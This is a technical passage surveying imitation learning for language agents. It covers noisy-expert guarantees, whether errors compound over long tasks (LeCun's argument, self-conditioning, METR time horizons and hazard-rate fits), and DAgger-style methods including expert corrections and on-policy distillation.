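In the general case, Sriraman and colleagues proved that about H² · log |Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) rounds are enough. In each round, the learner plays a whole task and the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reached. At 5% noise, going from 100 to 200 turns multiplies the number of rounds by 4 and the number of demonstrations in the other formula by 169. The general guarantee can still require a lot of work from the expert, because at 100 turns H² alone is 10,000, well above the 187 in the table.

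A stronger guarantee applies if the clean expert always takes the same action in a given state and the noise is spread over many possible actions. The number of rounds needed then does not depend on the horizon, and 5% noise increases that number by about 11%. The learner also doesn't need to know the noise rate or what kind of slips to expect, whereas the general theorem assumes it knows both.

### The arithmetic and GSM-8K experiments

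Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on two tasks in which a model writes out its reasoning, so each token counts as a turn. Their method, NAIL, queries the expert at states the learner reaches by always choosing its most probable token. In standard on-policy distillation, the learner samples its tokens and the stronger model scores the output. The researchers tried both methods with each direction of the KL divergence.

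In the first task, a small transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) and wrote down each running sum. Until its first wrong sum, the noisy expert replaced 20% of the sums with random digits, some of which happened to be correct. After that, everything it wrote was random. About 9,000 of its 3 million demonstrations (0.3%) contained no error. Cloning learned fastest from a clean expert, but both cloning and standard on-policy distillation failed to learn the task from the noisy one, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

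The failure of on-policy distillation shows that querying the expert in the learner's own states is not enough if those states are full of mistakes. The simulated expert also gave random answers after any mistake by the learner, and sampling made such mistakes more frequent. This design was deliberately pessimistic, because a real expert can often point out an earlier error. In some versions with shorter sums or less noise, a little noise even helped cloning.

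The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school maths word problems. A Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters learned from one with 1 billion. The smaller model initially solved 9.1% of the test problems and the larger one 59.9%. With the normal expert, every method that queried it did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40%. The learner was much smaller than the expert and probably could not represent its policy, which is a more likely reason for the gap than noise.

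The researchers made the expert noisy by raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 4. The expert then solved none of the problems and often wrote random characters. Cloning it left the learner worse than before training. According to the paper's main text, only the version of NAIL with the reverse KL divergence remained effective, but according to its appendix, both versions improved on the untrained learner. On both accounts, at least one version learned something useful from an expert that solved nothing, because the expert's probabilities for single tokens still contained information. However, a developer would not choose an expert this noisy, and neither task involved tools or an environment that responds.

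### Copying people and copying a stronger model

An agent that copies people is closest to the noisy case. People mistype commands, lose track of long tasks and solve the same problem in different ways. They also use information that the recording leaves out, such as a conversation with a colleague, so the problem is partly misspecified too. Keeping only demonstrations whose final result passes a test removes those that a mistake ruined, but not those in which the person made a mistake and corrected it. The theorem supports asking the person what they would do in the states the learner reaches. At five minutes per turn and $100 an hour, doing this for one 100-turn attempt costs $833, as much as a new demonstration.

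A stronger model can answer the same questions for far less money, and the developer can reduce its noise by sampling at a lower temperature. The main difficulty is then misspecification, at least when the learner is much smaller. The stronger model's answers may also become less useful as the learner strays. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), a study of models that write long chains of reasoning, found that the stronger model's guidance gets steadily worse further along the learner's output. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* found that a stronger model could still finish agent tasks from late, unfamiliar states. These findings are compatible because finishing a task and scoring another model's next token are different skills.

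Cloning a stronger model of the same size and design comes closest to meeting the conditions of Foster and colleagues' theorem, because the learner can probably represent the expert's policy. Cloning should therefore work well on long tasks in this case. In practice, on-policy distillation often still beats it, and Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the expert's remaining noise explains this.

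## Whether errors compound in language agents on long tasks

In theory, the performance lost to an agent's mistakes can grow exponentially with the length of the task or not depend on it at all. Which happens in practice depends on what language agents do after a mistake. The public debate started from a much simpler calculation than any of the theorems.

### LeCun's argument

In March 2023, at a debate at New York University, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each chosen in light of the text so far. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

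P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ,

the formula quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. With e at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. A language agent can write tens of thousands of tokens in one task, so by this argument it should have no chance.

The algebra is fine, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out. The doubtful part is the assumption that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

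Tokens differ greatly in how much depends on them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates k key tokens, where the model makes a real choice, from the rest, which grammar and context mostly settle. The chance of a correct answer is then

(1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If a 10,000-token output has 20 key tokens, and the model gets each key token wrong 1% of the time and each other token wrong once in a million, the whole output is correct 81% of the time. If the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length, the chance of a correct output still falls exponentially, but far more slowly than if every token had a 1% error rate. For an agent, the key tokens might be the ones that name the file to edit.

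Errors can also be temporary. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model that reasons in writing may notice and correct a wrong estimate, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalises the decay argument but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, though a coding agent can revert a bad edit.

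Errors aren't independent either. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, usually runs an agent six times on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, only one task in 32 would have given six identical results. Much of the failure therefore comes from tasks the agent can't do, rather than from bad luck at some step.

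### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors can also depend on one another in a way that makes results worse than LeCun's formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They designed a task that required the model to carry out a plan but not to make one. The model received a dictionary that paired many common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the model's previous total, even if the previous one was wrong.

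All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors. Cloning trains the same kind of prediction, so a cloned policy could plausibly have the same weakness.

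Larger models handled long tasks better, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all earlier answers were correct, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

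Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to give the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or the model may be less influenced by its earlier turns because the program deletes its old reasoning after each turn. Deleting old turns also helped a model that did not reason first, which gives the second explanation some support. Telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results.

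Models could also complete many more steps within one turn when they reasoned before answering. Even the largest models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without reasoning first. When reasoning first, two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 2,176 and 432 steps respectively at 80% accuracy.

The model gets no feedback about its mistakes in this task, whereas it often would when working in a codebase. To study more realistic tasks, the researchers read annotated records of failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their own errors. They found something like self-conditioning in roughly 20% of failures in GAIA (a set of questions for assistants with tools), 33% in WebShop, and 48% in ALFWorld (a household game). These figures rest on the researchers' judgement, without a controlled comparison.

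*DeLoop* (2026) measures a narrower version of the problem, in which an agent repeats an earlier action and gets the same reply. The study collected such loops from the agent's own runs and trained the agent to prefer the action that had broken the loop. For Qwen3-32B, this cut the loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised task success from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops had therefore made the agent fail some tasks it was able to complete.

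### Constant, rising and repaired

Suppose an agent starts with a 1% chance of a mistake per turn. The rate might stay there. It might rise by some amount c with each earlier mistake, in which case the average rate at turn t is

e · (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this formula as a rough approximation, without fitting it to data. Alternatively, the rate might stay at 1% while the agent repairs most of its mistakes. The table gives the average number of unrepaired mistakes, with c set at two percentage points. In the last row, the agent repairs four out of five mistakes.

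| What happens after a mistake | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays the same | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The rate rises | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| The agent repairs most mistakes | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The patterns in the three rows differ only after the first mistake, so the chance of a flawless run is the same in each, and counting flawless runs can't distinguish them. To do that, an experimenter has to plant mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues did, or follow what happens after natural ones.

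### Half-lives

A larger body of evidence comes from success rates on tasks of different lengths. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and an agent's 50% horizon is the length at which a fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need. The 50% horizon, T₅₀, is then a half-life, as for a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate p is

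T_p = T₅₀ · ln p / ln 0.5.

Under this formula, the horizon is about a third of T₅₀ for 80% reliability, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then measured, had a T₅₀ of 59 minutes. The formula gives it an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15, and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, agents would reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after reaching 50%.

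Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many steps, each of which the agent must get right, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from errors. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new fit to METR's data used the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success at length t is

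exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the time scale. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower k means a rate that falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better, and the two curves' predictions differ greatly at high reliability. The table applies each curve to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The log-logistic row uses the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) and assumes an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a ratio between a sixth and a quarter.

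| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 2 hours | 2.9 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. People who need an agent to succeed 99% of the time therefore have little evidence of how long a task they can give it.

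### Why the curve doesn't settle it

A curve of this kind can fall even if agents don't get safer as they go along. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 90% risk. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate for all tasks would give 25% at two hours. The second hour looks much safer than the first only because most of the tasks that the agent has not failed by then are easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

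Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a log-logistic or Weibull curve can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, but found a way to test for one using repeated runs. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds (41% in the example). If the chance for the two short runs is higher, the second hour of the long task must be riskier than the first.

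In METR's older dataset, this test pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer dataset, it pointed to a rising rate for three of the five models with enough data, and an analysis limited to tasks with measured human times found a rising rate for none of ten models. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any of these analyses. But the test treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that goes on for longer. Long tasks may instead be harder from the start, and METR's data can't separate this from compounding because no task appears at more than one length.

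The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks hardly get harder for AI as human completion time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder as it rises outside that range.

Horizons have grown quickly. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR has since added longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and horizons now double every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant-rate model puts the risk of failure at about 0.03% per human-minute, against 1.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison is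 rough because the tasks changed. Still, whatever the shape of the curve, e has fallen so fast that LeCun's formula sets no fixed limit on task length.

### Studies that vary the training

Nearly all these agents were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so their results don't show how errors build up in an agent trained by imitation alone. A few 2026 studies compare training methods more directly.

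*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning in identical states. The trained model did not consistently choose better actions, and sometimes chose worse ones. Its advantage was that it recovered better after the researchers inserted a wrong action. Recovery takes extra turns, so a tight turn limit could shrink or even reverse the benefit of training. The starting model was not necessarily a clone of an expert, so the study is better evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning than about those of cloning.

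*Agent-R²* (2026) compares a base model, the same model after cloning, and the cloned model after reinforcement learning on 220 professional tasks. The base model fixed 60.7% of its numerical errors, the cloned model 79.6% and the final model 85.7%. The base model wrote its final document straight after an unfixed error in 55% of cases, the cloned model in 16% and the final model in 11%. Cloning brought most of the improvement on both measures, although each model was dealing with its own errors, which may not have been equally hard to fix.

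Language agents seem to benefit a great deal from demonstrations that include recovery from errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a model that operates a computer took over workflows in which something had already gone wrong. It detected the error 19.9% of the time before training, 23.6% after cloning successful runs, and 35.2% after cloning runs that recovered from errors in the same workflows. When the model started tasks afresh, it solved 24.5% of them at least once in three tries with the recovery data, against 13.8% without it. In *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), an agent that analyses satellite images made fewer errors after training on 1,200 demonstrations with failed attempts and repairs than after training on 1,200 flawless ones.

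The evidence is mixed on whether training on examples of correction helps models fix their mistakes. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned from examples of reconsidering an answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model turned a wrong answer into a right one 5.0% of the time when none of the examples showed such a correction and 5.3% when all of them did. One possible reason that results differ for agents is that an agent can look for signs of its mistake in the environment, while a model rereading its answer has only its own text.

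## Training on the states the learner itself reaches

A competent expert makes few errors, so its demonstrations show few recoveries, and the errors it does make may differ from the learner's. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) lets the learner act, records the states it reaches, collects the action the expert would have taken in each one, and trains the learner on those actions.

### DAgger line by line

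Ross and colleagues published the algorithm in 2011. Here π_E is the expert's policy, π̂ᵢ is the learner's policy in round i, and βᵢ is the chance that the expert acts on a given turn of that round.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any first policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the acting policy πᵢ = βᵢ · π_E + (1 − βᵢ) · π̂ᵢ.
3. Let πᵢ play several tasks from beginning to end.
4. Ask the expert for its action in every state visited, whoever acted there.
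5. Add these pairs of states and answers to D.
6. Clone the expert's answers on all of D to get π̂ᵢ₊₁.
7. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

With β₁ = 1, the first round is ordinary cloning. In the simplest version, β is zero in every later round, so the learner plays alone and the expert only labels the states it reaches. Line 5 keeps the earlier labels in the training set, so the learner does not forget the normal course of the task while it learns to recover from its mistakes.

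In the castle game with a ladder, the cloned learner that jumps 1% of the time spends about 1,050 turns in the moat over 100 games of 50 turns. The expert answers Jump on every one of those turns, and the next policy, trained on these answers, climbs out. However, the expert gives about 1,050 identical answers to teach one fact.

### The guarantee

Each round tests a policy on states that depend on the policy itself, so the states can't be known in advance. Theorists judge methods for such problems by their regret, which is how much worse the successive policies do on average than the best single policy chosen afterwards. A method is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

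Let eᵢ(π) be the error rate of π in the states of round i. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any one policy could have reached over all N rounds, and γ_N the regret. Then

(1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

When the learner plays alone, eᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is its error rate in the states it reaches itself. Cloning does not control this error rate. The N policies cannot all be worse than their average, so at least one has an error rate of ε_N + γ_N or less. If a single wrong action reduces the total reward by at most μ when the expert takes over afterwards, that policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about μ · H · ε_N plus a constant, a bound that grows linearly with the horizon H.

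Leaving out constants and logarithms, this takes about μH rounds, or 100 for a 50-turn task with μ = 2. If each round has only a few trajectories, the basic theorem requires about (μH)² rounds, or 10,000. Ross and colleagues used 20 rounds in their experiments, and a 2026 study of coding agents used five. The theorem therefore explains why the method can work but is of little use for planning a training run. There is also no guarantee that ε_N will be small, because states that follow a mistake may require difficult actions, and a small learner may not manage both those and the ordinary ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also notes that the bounds depend on the loss the learner can achieve in the states it visits. The proof does not strictly cover language models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters.

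### The games of 2011

The first test was Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering, and the learner was a linear model that converted a shrunken image of the screen into a joystick position five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With ordinary cloning, falls per lap did not decrease as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none included a recovery from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

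The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The cloned learner often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so no example showed what to do when Mario was already touching one. DAgger added those positions to the data, and Mario learned to get free. On stages about 4,250 units long, Mario travelled 2,980 on average when the expert never acted after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the turns halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a learner playing alone fills the early data with the same stuck position, and that occasional expert moves add variety. When the expert's share fell by only a tenth per round, learning was much slower.

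The third test was reading handwritten words letter by letter, using each prediction to help with the next. Accuracy was 82% when the model classified each letter separately, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, probably because a wrong prediction changes only a small part of the next input.

### What the method asks of people

A person demonstrating a task chooses where to go and sees the result of each action, but a person giving corrections for DAgger does neither. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, asked ten people to teach a robot to push one object away from a cluster. With 60 trajectories, robots trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, and robots trained on DAgger's corrections succeeded 40% of the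 time. For the corrections, participants had to name the right movement after the fact without seeing its effect, and their answers were highly inconsistent. The robot's mistakes also led to positions that needed more complicated manoeuvres than any in the demonstrations.

*HG-DAgger* (2018) attributes the inconsistency to missing feedback, since people control a machine well only if they can feel it respond. Letting the person act on some randomly chosen turns does not solve this, because constant switching feels like a lag in the controls. For a coding agent, the burden would be reading, since someone asked for the right command at turn 30 would first have to read 29 turns of the agent's confused search.

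Laskey and colleagues also questioned whether the corrections are necessary. In 100 simulated grid worlds with a perfect expert, DAgger did better than plain cloning when the learner was a simple linear model, but the two methods improved at the same rate when the learner was a deep decision tree that could represent the expert's policy. Language models are far more expressive than decision trees, so this is a serious argument for plain cloning. But the grid worlds made cloning easier, because on 16% of moves chance sent the agent to a square it had not chosen, so even the expert's demonstrations showed how to get back on course. Agents working in a codebase are not randomly moved off course in this way. A small language model also often cannot represent its expert's policy, which puts it closer to the linear case.

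Several methods ask people for less. HG-DAgger lets them take the controls when they see trouble. ThriftyDAgger, as *Physical AI* describes it, asks for help only in states that look unfamiliar or in which the robot seems likely to fail, so it depends on how well it estimates both. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, worked out what such a rule should be. The expert steps in only when the learner's intended action would cost more than a threshold p, and the loss is then at most

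p · H + δ · e · H²,

where δ is the share of turns on which the expert steps in and e is the learner's error rate on the examples collected there. With p = 0, the expert plays every turn and the formula gives the familiar bound for cloning, which is 25 lost turns for H = 50 and e = 1%. If p is 0.01 and the expert steps in on 2% of turns, the bound is 0.5 + 0.5, or one lost turn. The difficulty is in knowing what an action will cost before anyone takes it.

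*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduced AggreVaTe, a successor to DAgger. As Attia and Dayan describe it, the learner plays up to a random turn and tries an action there, and the expert finishes the task. The data record the total cost from that point on, and the learner trains to choose actions with a low cost. AggreVaTe can therefore learn that emailing the wrong client is worse than opening an unnecessary file, whereas DAgger counts each as one mistake. However, each trajectory the expert finishes provides only one cost measurement.

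### When a stronger model can answer

The 2026 study of coding agents used five rounds of 512 attempts. At 40 turns per attempt, about the most its learners usually took, the expert would have to answer some 102,000 questions. A person who needed five minutes for each would work for 8,500 hours and cost about $850,000 at $100 an hour. The study instead used an open model with 30 billion parameters as its expert, and ran all the play and training on four graphics processors.

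A model acting as the expert can answer without feedback and read 29 turns of confused searching in seconds, but answering at every turn costs more than playing the task. When a model plays, it stores its calculations for the text so far and processes only what is new. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a blog post about research with colleagues, Lauffer objects to DAgger partly because a simple implementation makes the expert reread the whole history for every question. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, an expert that rereads everything processes about 1.3 million tokens over 50 turns, compared with 50,000 if it processes only new text. At the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assumed, that is about $19 per attempt, still far less than the $417 a person would cost. A developer who runs the expert on their own machines can keep the stored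 calculations and avoid most of the rereading.

DAgger with a stronger model as the expert is therefore affordable wherever cloning that model is. The stronger model may still give poor answers in the states the learner reaches, and the three versions of DAgger for language agents handle this problem differently.

### The learner starts and the expert finishes

On-policy expert corrections, which Lauffer and colleagues proposed in December 2025, replace the expert's many short answers with one long one. The learner begins the task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the program swaps in the expert to finish it. The program rewrites the history in the expert's usual format, without indicating that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix.

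Because the expert finishes the task, the developer can run the tests and discard the failures, which isn't possible when the expert gives only single answers. The expert also reads the history from scratch only once. The developer then masks the learner's own turns from the loss, so the learner trains only on the expert's turns.

Both learners had already cloned thousands of demonstrations. Compared with further cloning, the corrections gave relative gains of 14% at 7 billion parameters and 13% at 32 billion on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 bug reports. The 13% gain reflects the larger model fixing 39.0% of the bugs with 961 demonstrations and 961 corrections, compared with 34.4% with 2,000 demonstrations, a difference of 23 bugs. It fixed 40.0% with 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrections, compared with 36.0% with 3,000 demonstrations. Mixing demonstrations and corrections worked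 better than using either alone.

The 32-billion-parameter learner's score depended on which turns and trajectories it was trained on. When it also trained on its own turns, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to its starting score of 31.2%. The smaller learner was unaffected by this change. Some trajectories passed the tests despite containing long loops, so Lauffer and colleagues removed any in which an agent repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files more than about 20 times in a row. Only 3.6% of the larger learner's trajectories had such loops, but keeping them lowered its score to 36.4%.

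Lauffer and colleagues also measured distribution shift directly. They collected 50 runs from each model on ten tasks, used another model to convert the history at each turn into a list of numbers, and calculated the distance between the cloned learners' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Corrections from later turns might therefore be more useful, and scores were slightly higher for later switches: 31.0% for switches in the first seven turns, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. However, the difference between the lowest and highest scores is only eight bugs.

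DAgger's guarantee does not carry over to expert takeovers, because the expert's actions determine which states are reached after the switch. The corrections also go out of date as the learner changes. Ishmam and Marino's results with small web agents showed that takeovers do not help in every setting.

### Learner and expert take turns

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original DAgger. On each turn, either the expert or the learner is chosen at random to act, but the expert always gives the action it would take, and the learner trains on all of these actions. The expert's share of the turns was 100% in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three. In a second version, which they call "AggreVaTe-style", the learner plays first and the expert finishes. The learner only copies the expert's actions and never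 sees their costs, so this version has more in common with Lauffer and colleagues' corrections than with AggreVaTe.

The learners were two Qwen3 models, and the tasks came from SWE-Gym, a set of real bugs with tests. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified bugs that each model fixed. The other 34 would not run on the researchers' system.

| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
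| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Learner and expert take turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Taking turns performed best at both model sizes. At 8 billion parameters, it beat distillation by 3.6 points, or about 17 bugs, which is little more than one standard error if the two results are independent. Its 6.4-point lead over cloning is more reliable.

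The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak evidence because that learner practised on 293 tasks instead of 2,338 and started from a model that rarely succeeded. The cloned learner also had less data, because it trained only on the 684 expert trajectories that passed the tests. The learners in the last three rows went through five rounds of up to 512 trajectories and kept any that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the patch worked. The researchers partly corrected for this difference in data by comparing the 4-billion-parameter learners at equal numbers of training samples. On 100 of the SWE-bench bugs, cloning peaked at 20% and fell to 19% with more data, while taking turns reached 26%.

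Every expert-trained model learned, among other things, to submit a patch. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model submitted one for 52% of the bugs, and the cloned model did so for 98%. Models trained with the other methods submitted patches about as often as the cloned one, so their advantage over it must come from better patches.

Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the learner differed from the expert in states the learner itself reached. At several points in training, they had the 4-billion-parameter learner attempt 100 tasks and averaged the per-token KL(learner‖expert). Under cloning, this average fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With either mixed method, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

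Further training on the expert's states made the learner act less like the expert in the states it reached itself, which is close to a direct observation of the problem DAgger was designed for. The cause could be distribution shift, as the study concludes, or the learner may have begun to memorise a small dataset. Measuring the divergence on held-out demonstrations would help to distinguish these explanations.

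The experiment also differs considerably from pure DAgger, whose guarantee requires the expert's average share of turns to shrink towards zero. The expert always played at least 60% of the turns, so the learner took the first five turns alone in only about 1% of attempts (0.4⁵) and almost never played 40 turns unaided. The study therefore tested training on the expert's path with frequent interruptions by the learner.

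### The expert scores the learner's own tokens

On-policy distillation does without the expert's actions altogether. The learner plays alone, and the expert reads the result and reports how probable it would have found each token. The reward for a token y is

r = log π_E(y | state) − log π(y | state).

Suppose the learner is equally likely to submit its patch or run the tests, while the expert would run the tests 95% of the time and submit 5% of the time. If the learner submits, the reward is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.30. If it runs the tests, the reward is log(0.95/0.5), or +0.64. The average is −0.83, which equals −KL(learner‖expert). Raising the average reward therefore lowers this divergence in the states the learner visits. Minimising KL(learner‖expert) lets the learner settle on one action the expert would be likely to take, whereas cloning pushes it to cover everything the expert does.

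*TurnOPD* (2026) traces on-policy distillation to two earlier systems, MiniLLM and GKD. Much of the method's present popularity comes from *On-Policy Distillation*, a report published in October 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines. The report compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, and cloning to watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move of the novice's own games. Once the expert is loaded, the learner writes, the expert computes the probabilities of the learner's tokens in a single pass, and an ordinary reinforcement learning update uses r as the advantage of each token. The expert writes nothing, and scoring can begin before the learner finishes its attempt.

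An 8-billion-parameter model that had cloned answers to 400,000 prompts scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts raised this to 70%. Thinking Machines estimated that cloning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, assuming its scores continued on the same trend. By that estimate, on-policy distillation takes 9 times less computation if the demonstrations already exist and 30 times less if the expert has to write them. Qwen3's developers reported measured results rather than extrapolations. Starting from a cloned model that scored 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

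These are single answers to mathematics problems, with no environment that reacts. In one of the report's examples, the learner treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The expert gave low scores to the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. In an agent's task, the expert may likewise give a low score to the choice of the wrong file but not to the later edits to that file. A DAgger expert asked for the next action during those edits could go back and open another file.

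The method also needs the expert's probabilities for text that the expert did not write. According to Lauffer, most commercial interfaces do not provide these, which rules out many of the strongest models as experts. If the expert and learner split text into different tokens, their probabilities also cannot be compared token by token. DAgger and expert corrections need only the expert's text.

### Weak learners and unfamiliar states

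All of Thinking Machines' main experiments start from a model with some relevant training, because this kind of distillation can only choose among things the learner already does. Li, Qiang and colleagues started distillation from models that had not cloned the expert, and these models' early attempts were mostly useless. After about 3,000 samples, the distilled learner fixed 13% of the 100 bugs, compared with 20% for the learner that took turns with the expert. A short stage of cloning first might have closed much of this gap, so distillation can probably do better than the table shows.

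Even a useful attempt can lead to states where the expert is little help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCOD*, distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into much smaller ones on the household game ALFWorld. With learners of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the divergence between learner and expert grew during training, and the success rate collapsed to nearly zero. The divergence also grew from turn to turn within an attempt. To prevent this, they begin with short stretches of play and lengthen them during training. In one version, the learner starts by playing only the first few turns. In the other, the program replays a successful expert trajectory almost to the end and the learner finishes it, taking over earlier as training goes on. This improved success rates by up to 18 points over plain distillation.

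In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mix expert turns with the learner's, as DAgger's second line does. The expert plays every turn at first, and its share falls to zero over the first 80% of training. The learner clones the expert's turns and receives scores on its own turns. The table gives average success rates on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop.

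| Learner | Untrained | Plain distillation | Lengthening stretches | Fading expert turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.6% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| 1.7B | 6.6% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| 4B | 17.1% | 21.1% | 23.1% | 25.4% |

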